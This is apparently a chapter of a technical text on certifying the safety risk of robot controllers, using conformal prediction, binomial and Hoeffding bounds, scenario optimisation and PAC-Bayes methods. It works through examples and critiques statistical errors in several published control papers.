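The marginal guarantee does limit how common such situations can be. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) uses Markov's inequality to show that at most a share α/r of situations can have a risk of r or more. With α = 5%, at most 10% of situations can have a risk of 50% or more, and at most 5% can have a risk of 100%. The snow robot reaches this second limit exactly. The paper also derives a bound that uses the variance of the risk across situations. On four public data sets, estimates of this variance were between 0.007 and 0.015. With a variance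 of 0.01, at least 90% of situations have a risk of at most 35%, which is lower than the 50% from Markov's inequality but still far above the nominal 5%.

An engineer who wants protection in snow can lower the overall risk level. Barber and colleagues show that an overall level of α × s keeps the risk at or below α in any group that makes up at least a share s of cases. If snow makes up 5% of cases, keeping the risk in snow at or below 5% requires an overall level of 0.25%, and the margins become very wide. They also prove that no method can do much better if it has to protect every possible group of that size.

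A guarantee is easier to obtain for groups named in advance. Vovk proves that calibrating separately within each group gives a valid marginal bound for each. However, each group needs its own data, and 1,000 recorded episodes would contain only about 50 with snow. Marques and Berenson (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration*, similarly divide a robot's possible states and actions into regions and calibrate its dynamics model separately in each, so that a planner can tell which regions are poorly modelled. Even with separate calibration, a guarantee for "snow" still averages over light flurries and blizzards.

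### Why no data set covers every exact state

The natural next demand is a guarantee at the exact state x in which the robot finds itself:

P(V | x) ≤ α for every x

For prediction regions, where V means that the outcome falls outside the region, this is impossible in any useful sense under the following conditions:

- The method has a finite amount of data.
- The guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of independent data, which makes it distribution-free.
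- It must hold at the full level 1 − α for each exact state, and not only on average over a neighbourhood.
- The state in question has probability zero of occurring exactly, as with positions and speeds on a continuous scale.

At almost every such state, the region must have infinite expected length. Barber and colleagues state this result, which goes back to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, give a short proof that also covers outcomes with a limited range. For those outcomes, the region's expected size must be at least 1 − α times the whole range. A method that ignores the data can achieve this minimum by outputting the whole range with probability 1 − α and nothing otherwise.

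The proof works by changing how the system behaves at only one exact state. The recorded data almost surely do not contain that state, so the change does not affect them. A method that must be right for both the original and the changed system therefore has to allow for any outcome at that state. The same reasoning applies to a robot's crash risk, since tests from other starting points provide no information about the risk from one exact starting point unless some assumption connects them.

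Each workaround drops one of the conditions. If a robot always starts from the same dock, that start has positive probability, so the engineer can calibrate on it alone. If the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus Gaussian noise, the standard regression interval is exact at every input, as Tibshirani and colleagues show. If nearby states behave similarly, data from neighbouring states become informative, but the results of this kind that Barber and colleagues cite hold only as the amount of data goes to infinity. In the linear and smooth cases, the guarantee depends on the assumption about the system being true.

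### Similar claims that mean something else

An asymptotic result describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. An example is the usual 95% interval for a proportion, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the proportion observed in n trials. If a robot completes 20 episodes without a crash, p̂ and the width of the interval are both zero, which suggests that the robot never crashes. But a robot that crashes in 10% of episodes has a 12% chance of completing 20 in a row. One method can have both kinds of result. Marques and Berenson's method has a finite-sample guarantee for each of its regions, but only an approximate, asymptotic one for exact states.

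A Bayesian credible interval contains the unknown quantity with a stated probability, given the data and a prior distribution. After the same 20 clean episodes, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of 13.3% on the crash probability. A more optimistic prior, Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1%, gives 2.5%. The difference comes entirely from the prior. How often such limits are right in repeated use depends on how well the prior matches reality. Marques and Berenson similarly argue that uncertainty estimates from ensembles and Gaussian processes are often not valid as long-run frequencies.

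A worst-case robust guarantee holds for every disturbance in a stated set and involves no probability. It is stronger than a probabilistic guarantee while the disturbances stay in the set, but it no longer applies once they leave it. It can also be restrictive. In simulations, Lee and colleagues could raise the upper limit on the car's acceleration by an average of 5.90 m/s² by replacing worst-case enforcement with a probabilistic limit. But a region that contains 95% of future trajectories places no limit on the other 5%. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that such a region need not be close to the full set of states the system can reach.

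A predictor is well calibrated on average if events it gives a 5% probability happen 5% of the time. Someone who predicts a 5% crash probability for the snow robot every day is perfectly calibrated in this sense, even though the prediction is badly wrong every day. Average calibration is also a weak basis for planning because the plans that score best are often those whose risk the model underestimates, a problem known as model exploitation.

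### Expected cost and the chance of a violation

Some methods limit the expected cost of violations instead of their probability. If the cost is the distance by which the robot crosses a line, the expected cost is 1 cm when the robot crosses by 1 cm in every episode, and also when it crosses by 1 m in 1% of episodes and stays behind it in the rest. A limit on expected cost bounds the violation probability only if every violation has at least some minimum cost c greater than zero. The probability is then at most the expected cost divided by c.

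A cost of 1 for each time step in violation, as in the CAP example, meets this condition. However, a limit of 0.05 on the expected cost also rules out a robot that crosses the line in only 1% of episodes but stays over it for 50 steps each time, because its expected cost is 0.5.

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, avoid both problems by counting only the first violation. They add a state variable that equals 1 at the step where the system first violates the constraint and 0 at every other step. Its sum over an episode is 1 if there was any violation and 0 otherwise, so the expected sum equals the probability of a violation.

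This works even for an episode with no end. If the conditional risk stayed above some fixed positive value at every step, a violation would be certain to happen eventually. A limit such as 10% over an infinite horizon therefore requires the probability of a first violation at each step to shrink fast enough that the sum over all steps stays below 10%. Cordiano and colleagues show that this can happen even with unbounded disturbances, for example if their effect fades as the system settles.

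### An infinite-horizon controller close to its target

Cordiano and colleagues penalize the first violation with a weight λ. Unlike the penalty weight of the previous section, this λ multiplies the violation probability itself, and the algorithm raises it whenever that probability exceeds the limit. They prove that the exact solution satisfies the limit for every starting state at which λ stays finite. Computing the exact solution is impractical for continuous states, so they approximate it with neural networks trained on 200 sampled states.

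Cordiano and colleagues tested the trained controller on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a rectangular obstacle with probability at least 90%. They ran 500 simulations from each of 185 starting points. The vehicle hit the obstacle in at most 10% of runs from 168 of the starting points, in 10–20% from 11, and in 20–71% from the other 6. They attribute such deviations to approximation errors in the learning or to limited training data.

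This is a good result for most starts but not a guarantee for any, because the proof applies to the exact solution and the vehicle used the networks. Nobody has bounded the difference, and Cordiano and colleagues list doing so as future work. Their word "learning" could also mislead, because the controller knows the true dynamics and the distribution of the disturbances, so the experiment leaves out errors in a learned dynamics model.

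By chance, a start with a true risk of 11% has about a one in four probability of showing 10% or less in 500 runs, so some of the 168 starts could be slightly over the limit, and some of the 11 starts in the next group could be within it. A rate of 71%, however, is far too high to be due to chance. The simulations also cover only a limited number of steps (30 in the example that Cordiano and colleagues describe in detail), whereas the constraint covers all future time.

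The tests give little information about starting points between the 185, where the networks may be better or worse. The risk can be high at some points, as it is at the six worst starts, even when it is low at most others. The average risk, with all starts weighted equally, may still be below 10%. In that case the controller would satisfy a marginal limit despite hitting the obstacle in up to 71% of runs from its worst start.

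For a single starting point, the number of collisions in the 500 runs is enough to calculate the missing guarantee, an upper bound on the risk over the simulated horizon with a stated δ. This is possible because the trained controller no longer changes and the runs are independent.

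## Guarantees from sampled episodes

To obtain the simplest certificate, the engineer freezes the controller, runs it in n fresh episodes and counts the episodes with a violation. The episodes must be independent and come from the same distribution as future use. This method requires no model of the robot and no assumption about the shape of its error distribution.

### Counting violations

If the controller's true risk per episode is p, the probability that n independent episodes all pass without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineer finds the value of p at which this probability equals δ:

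(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

and reports it as the upper limit on the risk. If the true risk is higher than this limit, a clean record has a probability below δ. The engineer therefore makes a false claim with probability at most δ. With δ = 5%, 299 clean episodes certify a risk of at most 1%, and 2,995 certify at most 0.1%. For small risks at this confidence the limit is close to 3/n.

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this to tests with k violations. Its upper limit is the value of p that solves

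Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes from n. The left side is the probability of k or fewer violations. For the robot that drove through the passage in 500 test episodes, the claim of at most 5% risk at 99% confidence is justified if the robot touched the wall in 13 episodes or fewer. That is an observed rate of 2.6%, about half the rate in the claim.

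Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler limit:

p ≤ k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The square-root term also appears in Vovk's crude correction. For 500 episodes and δ = 1% it equals 6.8 percentage points, so Hoeffding's inequality could not establish the 5% claim even if the robot never touched the wall. The inequality holds for any score between 0 and 1, including scores that vary far more than a rare yes-or-no event, so its bound is loose when violations are rare. It is useful for scores such as the fraction of an episode that the robot spends too close to a wall.

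| Claim at 95% confidence | Episodes, no violation | Episodes, one violation allowed | Episodes by Hoeffding, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| risk at most 1% | 299 | 473 | 14,979 |
| risk at most 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 1,497,867 |

The engineer has to choose the number of episodes, n, before the test. If the engineer runs 299 episodes and, whenever the robot fails once, runs another 174 to reach the 473 that allow one failure, a controller with a risk just above 1% has two chances to pass. Its probability of passing is then 7.6% instead of 5%.

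The independence condition is also easy to break. Drgoňa, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Stochastic Parametric Differentiable Predictive Control Policies*, trained a neural network to stabilise a simulated system. They drew 3,333 starting states, simulated 10 random disturbance sequences from each, and used n = 33,330 in Hoeffding's inequality, but runs from the same starting state tend to succeed or fail together. A valid calculation averages the ten outcomes from each starting state and uses n = 3,333. They also set δ = 0.99 and reported 99% confidence, although in their own formula the confidence is 1 − δ, or 1%. They reported a failure limit of 0.49%, whereas the same results give about 3% with δ = 0.01 and n = 3,333. Even that figure is valid only if the test runs played no part in training, and the description of the experiment suggests that they were the training data.

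### Very rare failures

The number of clean episodes needed grows in proportion to 1/p, which makes direct testing impractical for the rarest and worst events. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, gives the best-known calculation of this kind. The fatality rate for human drivers in the United States was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This figure follows from the zero-violation formula, with each mile treated as an episode. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

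The certificate would apply only to the software that drove those miles. A manufacturer that updates the software every few months would never finish the test for any version. Treating miles as independent samples is also doubtful, because consecutive miles share a driver, a road and the weather.

Engineers need far fewer episodes to certify a bound on the rate of more frequent events, such as near misses or light contact, than on the rate of deaths. However, a low rate of near misses does not tightly bound the rate of deaths unless someone can show how the two rates are related.

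### Certifying an uncertainty penalty

The count does not depend on how the controller chooses its actions, so it also applies to a planner with an arbitrary penalty weight. In Wang's arena, for example, the planner with λ = 5 had a 34% collision rate. Taken on its own, this result gives an upper bound of about 40% on the collision risk at 95% confidence, even though the penalty showed no sign of helping.

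An engineer usually wants to try several weights and keep the best, which raises the chance of a false claim. Suppose 20 candidate weights all have a true risk just above 1%, and each runs in its own 299 episodes. Each has a 5% chance of a clean record, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates, which by Boole's inequality keeps the total probability of a false claim at or below δ. With 20 candidates, dividing a δ of 5% leaves 0.25% for each, so each needs 597 clean episodes for the 1% claim.

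The increase from 299 to 597 episodes is modest because the required number grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. A thousand candidates would need 986 episodes each. In a simulator, all candidates can share the same starting states and disturbances, because Boole's inequality doesn't require the tests of different controllers to be independent. On a real robot, 20 candidates would need 11,940 separate runs.

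Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2021), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, applied this to a simulated kite that tows a boat and must stay at least 100 m above the water, though it pulls hardest near that limit. They trained four neural networks to imitate a slower predictive controller, each with a different back-off, the extra height the controller tries to keep above 100 m. They wanted at most 2% of one-minute flights to drop below the limit, with δ = 10⁻⁶ for all four networks together. Their formula required 1,388 simulated flights and allowed up to three violations.

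| Back-off | Flights below 100 m, of 1,388 | Average pull (kN) | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 728 | 227.5 | no |
| 2 m | 8 | 226.0 | no |
| 4 m | 3 | 224.2 | yes |
| 6 m | 1 | 222.2 | yes |

They chose the 4 m back-off, which reduces the pull by 1.5%. The 2 m network failed certification, although its observed violation rate was 0.6%, because the required confidence was extremely high. An exact binomial calculation would have certified it too if δ had been fixed at 10⁻⁴ before the test.

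The method also shows by how much a network passes or fails. Karg and colleagues record the lowest height in each flight, discard the three worst flights and certify the height from the fourth worst. For the 4 m network, at most 2% of flights come within 0.32 m of the limit or fall below it. For the 2 m network, at most 2% fall more than 0.27 m below the limit. An engineer who can tolerate a 30 cm shortfall could therefore accept the 2 m network, even though it failed.

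### Choosing a penalty factor by validation

Mammarella, Alamo and colleagues (2020), in *A probabilistic validation approach for penalty function design in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, used the same theorem to choose the weight of a penalty. Their penalty applies to planned constraint violations, not to uncertainty. A planner with strict constraints may find no permitted plan after a large disturbance, so they let it break the constraints at a price of ρ per unit of violation. The method has four steps:

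1. Choose a finite list of factors, in their case 100 values of ρ between 1 and a million, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale.
2. Simulate the controller with each factor from the same 2,614 random starting states and disturbance sequences, for 20 time steps.
3. Add up the amount by which each run exceeds its limits, and take the 60th largest total for each factor.
4. Choose a factor by comparing these totals with the cost of control.

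With probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁶, at most 5% of future runs exceed the recorded total, for all 100 factors at once. The engineer can therefore look at every result before choosing a factor.

At the chosen ρ = 100, the certified total violation was about 0.05, which is small compared with the limits of 2 and 3 on the system's two states. Even so, 40% of the 2,614 runs broke a constraint at least once, because the certificate limits the size of violations and not their frequency. The same runs could also be used to bound the frequency. Hoeffding's inequality, with δ still divided among the 100 factors, implies that at most about 46% of runs break a constraint.

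This 40% may be surprising because the planner also used safety margins that Mammarella and colleagues calculated from 2,448 sampled disturbance sequences. Those margins limit the risk of violation to 5% for each constraint at each step of a plan. As they point out, this bound applies to the planner's predictions, not to the closed loop. The planner can also break the tightened constraints by accepting a penalty, and each run has many steps at which a violation can occur. Only the second set of simulations tested the finished controller's behavior.

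### Retuning after a failed test

Suppose none of the 20 weights passes. The engineer watches the failed episodes, notices that the robot cuts one corner too closely, adjusts the controller and replays the same 597 starting states and disturbances, this time with no violations. The zero-violation formula does not apply to this result, because the new controller was not on the list when the engineer drew the episodes. An extreme example is a controller that recognises the 597 recorded starting states and avoids violations only from those. It would always pass this test, however high its risk from other starting states, so passing is no evidence about new episodes.

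Fresh episodes solve this problem, but every new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The engineer can split δ among the attempts in advance, for example by allowing half for the first test, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third and so on. The total then never exceeds δ, however many attempts follow. For the 1% claim with a total δ of 5%, the first three tests need 368, 437 and 505 clean episodes.

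A published algorithm shows how such errors can arise. Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie (2022), in *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies with Guarantees*, train a neural controller by penalising constraint violations in simulation and then certify it with Hoeffding's inequality. As written, their procedure draws a set of starting states, trains on it and tests from the same states. If the test fails, it draws a larger set and repeats with the same δ. The tested score also averages two outcomes, whether the run was stable and whether it met its constraints, but the claim is that both hold. If stability fails in 10% of runs and the constraints fail in a different 10%, the average score is 90% although only 80% of runs succeed on both.

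These errors do not show that the controllers were bad, and they are easy to correct. The engineer can train and test on separate episodes, split δ among the attempts, and count a run as a success only if it meets both conditions. Drgoňa and colleagues also use the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) and raises the number of clean episodes needed for the 1% claim from 14,979 to 18,445.

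### Optimising on the sampled episodes

An engineer who keeps a separate test set cannot use all the data to design the controller. Scenario optimisation, which Calafiore and Campi brought to control design in 2006, needs no test set. The engineer draws N scenarios, each a possible sequence of disturbances, and finds the controller that minimises the design objective while meeting its constraints in all of them. The theory then bounds the risk that this controller violates a constraint in a new scenario, even though the engineer used all N scenarios to design it.

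The classic result covers convex problems. These are problems in which the cost and the constraints have a bowl-like shape, so that every local optimum is a global one. The number of scenarios must satisfy

N ≥ (2/ε) × ( ln(1/β) + d )

Here ε is the accepted risk, β is the probability that the certificate is false, and d is the number of quantities the optimiser can adjust. The rest of the text calls the first two α and δ, while d is new. For ε = 0.05, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, the formula gives 953 scenarios.

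The number of adjustable quantities, d, matters because at most d scenarios determine the solution of a convex problem. Removing any other scenario leaves the solution unchanged. For example, if the engineer adjusts only one safety margin and makes it just large enough to cover every recorded error, the largest error sets the margin. The remaining episodes then provide evidence about whether that margin is large enough.

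The formula above is a simplification. An exact binomial version reduces the requirement from 953 episodes to about 640, and for d = 1 it gives the same number as the zero-violation test. A controller designed without these data would need 270 clean episodes for the same claim, so using the data for design adds about 370 episodes.

For a neural network with 15,000 weights, the simple formula would give about 600,000 scenarios, and it would not apply anyway because the problem is not convex. Zuliani, Balta and Lygeros (2024), in *Closed-loop Performance Optimization of Model Predictive Control with Robustness Guarantees*, use a result for non-convex problems by Campi, Garatti and Ramponi. It counts the scenarios that the design actually used, rather than the adjustable quantities. Their algorithm works as follows:

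1. Start with a controller tuned for a system without disturbances.
2. Simulate it in all M scenarios and find the one with the worst violation.
3. Move that scenario to a small training set and retune the controller on this set alone.
4. Repeat until the controller meets the constraints in all the remaining scenarios.

The k scenarios in the final training set form a support subsample, which means that running the algorithm on them alone produces the same controller. The other M − k scenarios then work like a test set. If the k scenarios had been fixed in advance, a controller with risk ε would pass the others with probability (1 − ε)^(M−k). The algorithm chose them after looking, so the proof applies Boole's inequality to all C(M, k) possible sets of that size and to all possible sizes. The resulting bound on the risk is

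ε(k) = 1 − ( β / (M × C(M, k)) )^(1/(M−k))

This is a Bonferroni correction in which every possible training set counts as a candidate.

Zuliani and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that carries a pendulum. The pendulum must stay within 0.2 radians of upright while the cart moves 3 m. Its physical properties varied by up to 5%, and random disturbances acted on the velocities. The algorithm used three of 1,000 scenarios, and they report a risk of at most 4.07% with β = 10⁻⁶ (the formula above gives 3.9%). The tuned controller broke no constraints in 1,000 new runs, whereas the original broke them in every run. The average cost rose by 12.5%.

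Those 1,000 new runs would certify a risk of at most 1.37% at the same confidence, without any theory of support subsamples. A fresh test is therefore the better way to certify the finished controller when simulation takes little computation. The support-subsample bound is more useful when each scenario comes from an expensive real experiment and the engineer cannot afford a second set. One drawback of the bound is that the engineer does not know k, and therefore the certified risk, until the algorithm stops. A version in which the user sets the risk beforehand is left to future work.

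### PAC-Bayes control

PAC-Bayes bounds take a different route to the same goal. Instead of one controller, the engineer trains a probability distribution P over controllers, and the robot draws a controller from it at the start of each episode. Before seeing the data, the engineer also fixes a prior distribution P₀. With probability at least 1 − δ over N sampled episodes, the following holds for every P at once:

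risk(P) ≤ observed rate(P) + √( ( KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ) / (2N) )

The observed rate is the violation rate over the N episodes, averaged over controllers drawn from P. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖P₀), measures how far training has moved P from the prior P₀. It is zero if P equals P₀ and grows as P concentrates on controllers that were unlikely under the prior. Because the bound holds for every P, the engineer can train on all the data and choose P to minimise the bound.

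If training selects one of 20 penalty weights and the prior gives each a probability of 1/20, the KL term is ln 20, which is exactly what the Bonferroni correction adds to ln(1/δ). An engineer who expects one weight to do well can give it a larger share of the prior, which makes the KL term smaller if training selects that weight. Unlike a Bayesian credible interval, the bound holds even if the prior is wrong, though a poor prior makes it looser.

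With 1,000 episodes, no violations, δ = 1% and a KL term of 20, the bound is 12.0%. With 10,000 episodes, it falls to 3.9%. A tighter version replaces the square root with a formula suited to rare events and gives 2.8% for 1,000 episodes. The KL term can be much higher than 20 for large neural networks, and the main difficulty is choosing a prior that keeps it small without using the same data.

In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2021) applied the method to robots that have to work in new environments. Each data point was an environment, such as one arrangement of obstacles, and the bound covered the average cost in new environments from the same distribution. They trained controllers for obstacle avoidance and grasping in simulation, and flew a small drone through real obstacle courses. The guarantee covers the average over controllers drawn at random from P, so if the engineer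 draws one controller and keeps it, its risk can be higher than the bound.

### Sampling the model as well as the disturbances

All these methods need episodes, and most use a simulator with known equations to generate them. *Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States* (Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues, 2023) addresses systems with uncertain equations and latent states, which no sensor measures directly. The engineer has only a record of past inputs and noisy outputs.

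One method starts from a prior over the unknown parameters and narrows it using recorded data. A sampling algorithm then draws K pairs, each with a possible set of parameters and a possible history of hidden states. Each pair, with random future noise, forms one scenario. If a fixed controller meets its constraints in all K scenarios, the zero-violation formula bounds its risk at 1 − β^(1/K). The scenarios differ in their parameters as well as their noise, so this risk includes the effect of model errors that the prior allows.

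The scenarios can also be used to optimise a sequence of inputs, with a separate guarantee for the result. A certified limit has to stay above the true risk for almost every set of scenarios the engineer could have drawn, so it is usually well above the true risk. In Karg and colleagues' kite example, the certified limit was 2% and the observed rate was 0.2%. Using more scenarios narrows this gap, but an engineer should not treat it as a safety margin, because an error in the assumptions could easily eliminate it.

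The bound assumes that the real system is a plausible draw from the prior and that the K samples are independent draws from the updated distribution. The sampling algorithm meets the second condition only approximately, because it produces a long chain of related samples. The user discards the early ones and keeps only, say, every tenth of the rest. Lefringhausen and colleagues note that no theory guarantees how many early samples to discard. The bound therefore holds for finite K but depends on an algorithm with only asymptotic guarantees.

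The probability also changes meaning, because it is now an average over all the systems that remain plausible given the recorded data, while the engineer has only one system. A controller that is always safe on 95% of the plausible systems and always fails on the other 5% has a risk of 5% in this sense, but its risk on the engineer's system is either zero or 100%.

### From the simulator to the robot

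Simulated episodes certify the risk only under the simulator's distribution, no matter how many are run. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, a million runs without a failure will give a precise estimate of the risk on the simulated floor, which may differ from the risk on the real one.

Karg and colleagues tested how sensitive their kite was to one such error. They had certified it with starting angles, average wind speeds and an aerodynamic parameter drawn uniformly from fixed ranges. They then drew these quantities from three other distributions, two of which could produce values outside those ranges. The network with the 4 m back-off violated the limit in 1, 1 and 3 of 1,388 flights, compared with 3 originally. These results suggest that the choice of distributions made little difference, but every flight used the same equations for the kite, so the test provides little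 evidence about the effect of errors in those equations.

In principle, a bound on the simulator's error would extend the certificate to the real system. Suppose that at every state and action, the simulator's next-state distribution is within total variation distance η of the real one, and that the starting-state distributions match. Over H steps, the real risk is at most the simulated risk plus Hη. With 100 steps and η = 0.001, a certified risk of 1% in the simulator gives a bound of only 11% on the real system. Verifying such a small η at every state and action is the same problem that leaves MOPO's theorem without a usable penalty.

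It is more practical to design the controller in the simulator, where the engineer can retune and replay as often as necessary, and to keep the real robot for the final test. The real episodes then certify the frozen controller, and the guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the simulator. For the robot in the passage, 299 runs of 10 seconds each take about 50 minutes of driving, plus the time to return it to the start. Certifying a risk of at most 0.1% takes more than eight hours. During that time the battery drains, the wheels wear and the light changes, so the engineer has to spread the runs over the conditions in which the robot will work.

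## Conformal prediction regions as planning constraints

A count of violations in 299 test runs can show that a finished controller is safe enough, but if the controller fails, the count doesn't show how much clearance the planner should have kept. Split conformal prediction sets that clearance from the errors in recorded episodes, and the planner then enforces it as a constraint on every plan.

### A margin from ranks

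"Split" refers to the data. One part trains the model, and the engineer keeps the other part, the calibration data, for setting the margin:

1. Choose a score that is large when the prediction was bad, such as the largest tracking error towards the wall in an episode.
2. Compute the score for each of N calibration episodes.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
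4. Use this score as the margin in the planner.

The method works if the new episode is exchangeable with the calibration episodes, which means that reordering the N + 1 scores would not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1. It is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it is among the k smallest of all N + 1, which has probability k/(N + 1) ≥ 1 − α. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument makes no assumption about the model or the shape of the error distribution, so the margin is valid even when the model is bad, though it will be large.

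If k is greater than N, no recorded score is large enough and the margin is infinite. A finite margin requires at least 1/α − 1 episodes, which is 19 for α = 5%. With exactly 19, the margin is the largest score.

The probability k/(N + 1) is an average over calibration sets. If the scores are continuous, the coverage for one particular set, which is one minus its risk, has a Beta distribution with parameters k and N + 1 − k. To see why, replace each score with the probability that a new score falls below it. These probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1, and the k-th smallest of N independent uniform numbers has this Beta distribution.

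With N = 100 and α = 10%, the margin is the 91st smallest score. Coverage then averages 90.1% across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points, and is below 85% for 5.5% of them. With 1,000 episodes, the standard deviation falls to 0.9 points.

### From a pedestrian predictor to a tightened constraint

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, applied this to a robot that moves among pedestrians. The robot's own dynamics are known, and a neural network predicts where the pedestrians will walk. They assume that the robot's actions do not change how the pedestrians move. Their method, for an episode of T steps, is as follows:

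1. Divide the risk level α by T, so that each step gets α/T.
2. Run the predictor on every calibration trajectory. For each present time and each future time within the planning horizon, record the distance between the predicted and actual positions, taking the worst-predicted pedestrian.
3. For each pair of times, compute the conformal threshold C at level α/T.
4. While driving, accept only plans that keep the robot at least C plus the required safety distance from every predicted position.
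5. Execute the first action, observe the pedestrians again and replan.

If a pedestrian is within C of the predicted position, the triangle inequality ensures that the robot keeps at least the safety distance from the pedestrian. The method also works for any other constraint function that changes by at most L for each metre a pedestrian moves. The planner then tightens the constraint by L × C.

Because the robot replans after every action, the closed-loop proof needs only the regions one step ahead. By Boole's inequality, all T of these regions contain the pedestrians with probability at least 1 − α. The regions further ahead still help the planner avoid positions from which it will have no safe plan. The proof assumes that the planner finds a valid plan at every step.

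The first experiment used three simulated pedestrians, 2,000 calibration trajectories, 20 time steps and α = 5%. Each step received a risk of 0.25%, which made each threshold the fifth-largest calibration error. All the pedestrians stayed inside the regions predicted at the start in 498 of 500 test trajectories, or 99.6%, compared with the required 95%. Boole's inequality is loose here because a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly is probably outside several regions in a row. Following the initial plan to the end had an average cost of 414. Replanning lowered it to 367.1 because predictions made later have smaller errors.

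The second experiment placed a car at a junction with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. Lindemann and colleagues had 1,500 calibration trajectories and ran the planner twice a second for 30 seconds. The controller differed from the one in the theorem in three ways:

- They divided α by 30, although the run had 60 steps. Boole's inequality then limits the risk for the full run to 10% instead of 5%.
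- For each prediction distance, they used the smallest threshold found at any time in the run, so the regions were too small at most other times.
- They let the planner break the tightened constraint at a price, because the simulated car did not move exactly as their model predicted.

The car violated the safety distance in one of 100 test runs. Lindemann and colleagues' theorem does not cover the controller they tested, though they take this result as confirmation of it. If the 100 test trajectories played no part in the design, the count alone still gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 4.7% on the risk of violation, at 95% confidence.

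### One score for the whole episode

Dividing the risk among time steps requires a lot of calibration data. With 50 steps and a total risk of 5%, each step gets 0.1%, so a finite margin requires at least 999 calibration episodes. Alternatively, each episode can be given a single score, its largest error at any step. If the new episode's largest error is within the margin, so are its errors at every other step, which makes Boole's inequality unnecessary.

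| 50 steps, total risk 5% | Separate threshold at each step | Maximum over time |
|---|---|---|
| Risk per threshold | 0.1% | 5% |
| Episodes for a finite margin | 999 | 19 |
| Margin with 999 episodes | largest error at each step | 950th smallest maximum |

Nineteen episodes give a valid marginal guarantee but an unreliable margin. The true risk exceeds 10% for 13.5% of such calibration sets.

Another drawback is that the same margin applies at every step, although predictions are usually more accurate for the near future. The engineer can correct for this by dividing the error at each step by its typical size before taking the maximum, then multiplying the margin at each step by the typical size for that step. The typical sizes must come from the training data, because the rank argument requires a score that does not depend on the order of the calibration and test episodes.

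Vlahakis, Lindemann and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-free Optimal Control of Linear Stochastic Systems*, use a maximum-over-time score for systems of the form xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ, where A and B are known and the distribution of the disturbance w is not. They split the state into a planned part and an error e, and the controller adds a correction Ke to the planned action. The error then follows

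eₜ₊₁ = (A + BK)eₜ + wₜ

This equation does not contain the planned actions, so for a fixed K the errors have the same distribution whichever plan the optimiser chooses. Margins from old disturbance records therefore remain valid for new plans. Few nonlinear systems have this property. K must be fixed before calibration, so Vlahakis and colleagues choose it with separate training data.

The planner shrinks the ellipsoid of permitted states by the margin. Some space is sure to remain if the margin is smaller than the ellipsoid's shortest half-axis. The correction Ke also uses part of the available control effort, so the actions need a margin of their own. If both margins are set at the same risk level, the probability that the system breaks the state limit or the action limit can be up to twice that level.

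A shortage of calibration episodes can easily go unnoticed. *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) uses 1,000 calibration trajectories, a risk of 1% and episodes of 80 steps. Its algorithm divides the risk by 80, which sets the margin at the 1,001st smallest of 1,000 errors, so the margin is infinite. The paper nevertheless shows finite margins, which must come from a different calculation. A finite margin requires at least 7,999 trajectories under the printed rule, but only 99 if the score is the maximum error over time.

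### The passage and the detour with a conformal margin

For the robot with two routes, the score is the largest error towards the wall during a run through the passage. The engineer records 99 such runs. If a collision would damage the robot, the engineer can record them in an open hall with the wall marked on the floor, provided that the robot drives the same way there.

With N = 99 and α = 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the errors are Gaussian with a true spread of 0.6 m, their 95th percentile is 0.99 m, and the margin is typically within about 0.13 m of this value. The passage has only 0.6 m of clearance, so the planner rejects it and takes the detour. Unlike the planner with an uncertainty penalty, this planner does not use the 0.3 m that the learned model reported.

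The planner accepts the passage if the margin is at most 0.6 m, which happens when no more than four of the 99 calibration errors exceed 0.6 m. Each error has a 15.9% chance of exceeding 0.6 m, so the planner wrongly accepts the passage for only about 0.02% of calibration sets. When it does, the robot hits the wall in 15.9% of its runs, the same rate as without calibration.

The 5% guarantee still holds, because it limits the probability that the planner accepts the passage and the robot then hits the wall, which is 0.02% × 15.9%, or less than 0.004%. It does not limit the risk of a collision given that the planner has accepted the passage, and an engineer with one of the misleading calibration sets cannot tell from those data that anything is wrong.

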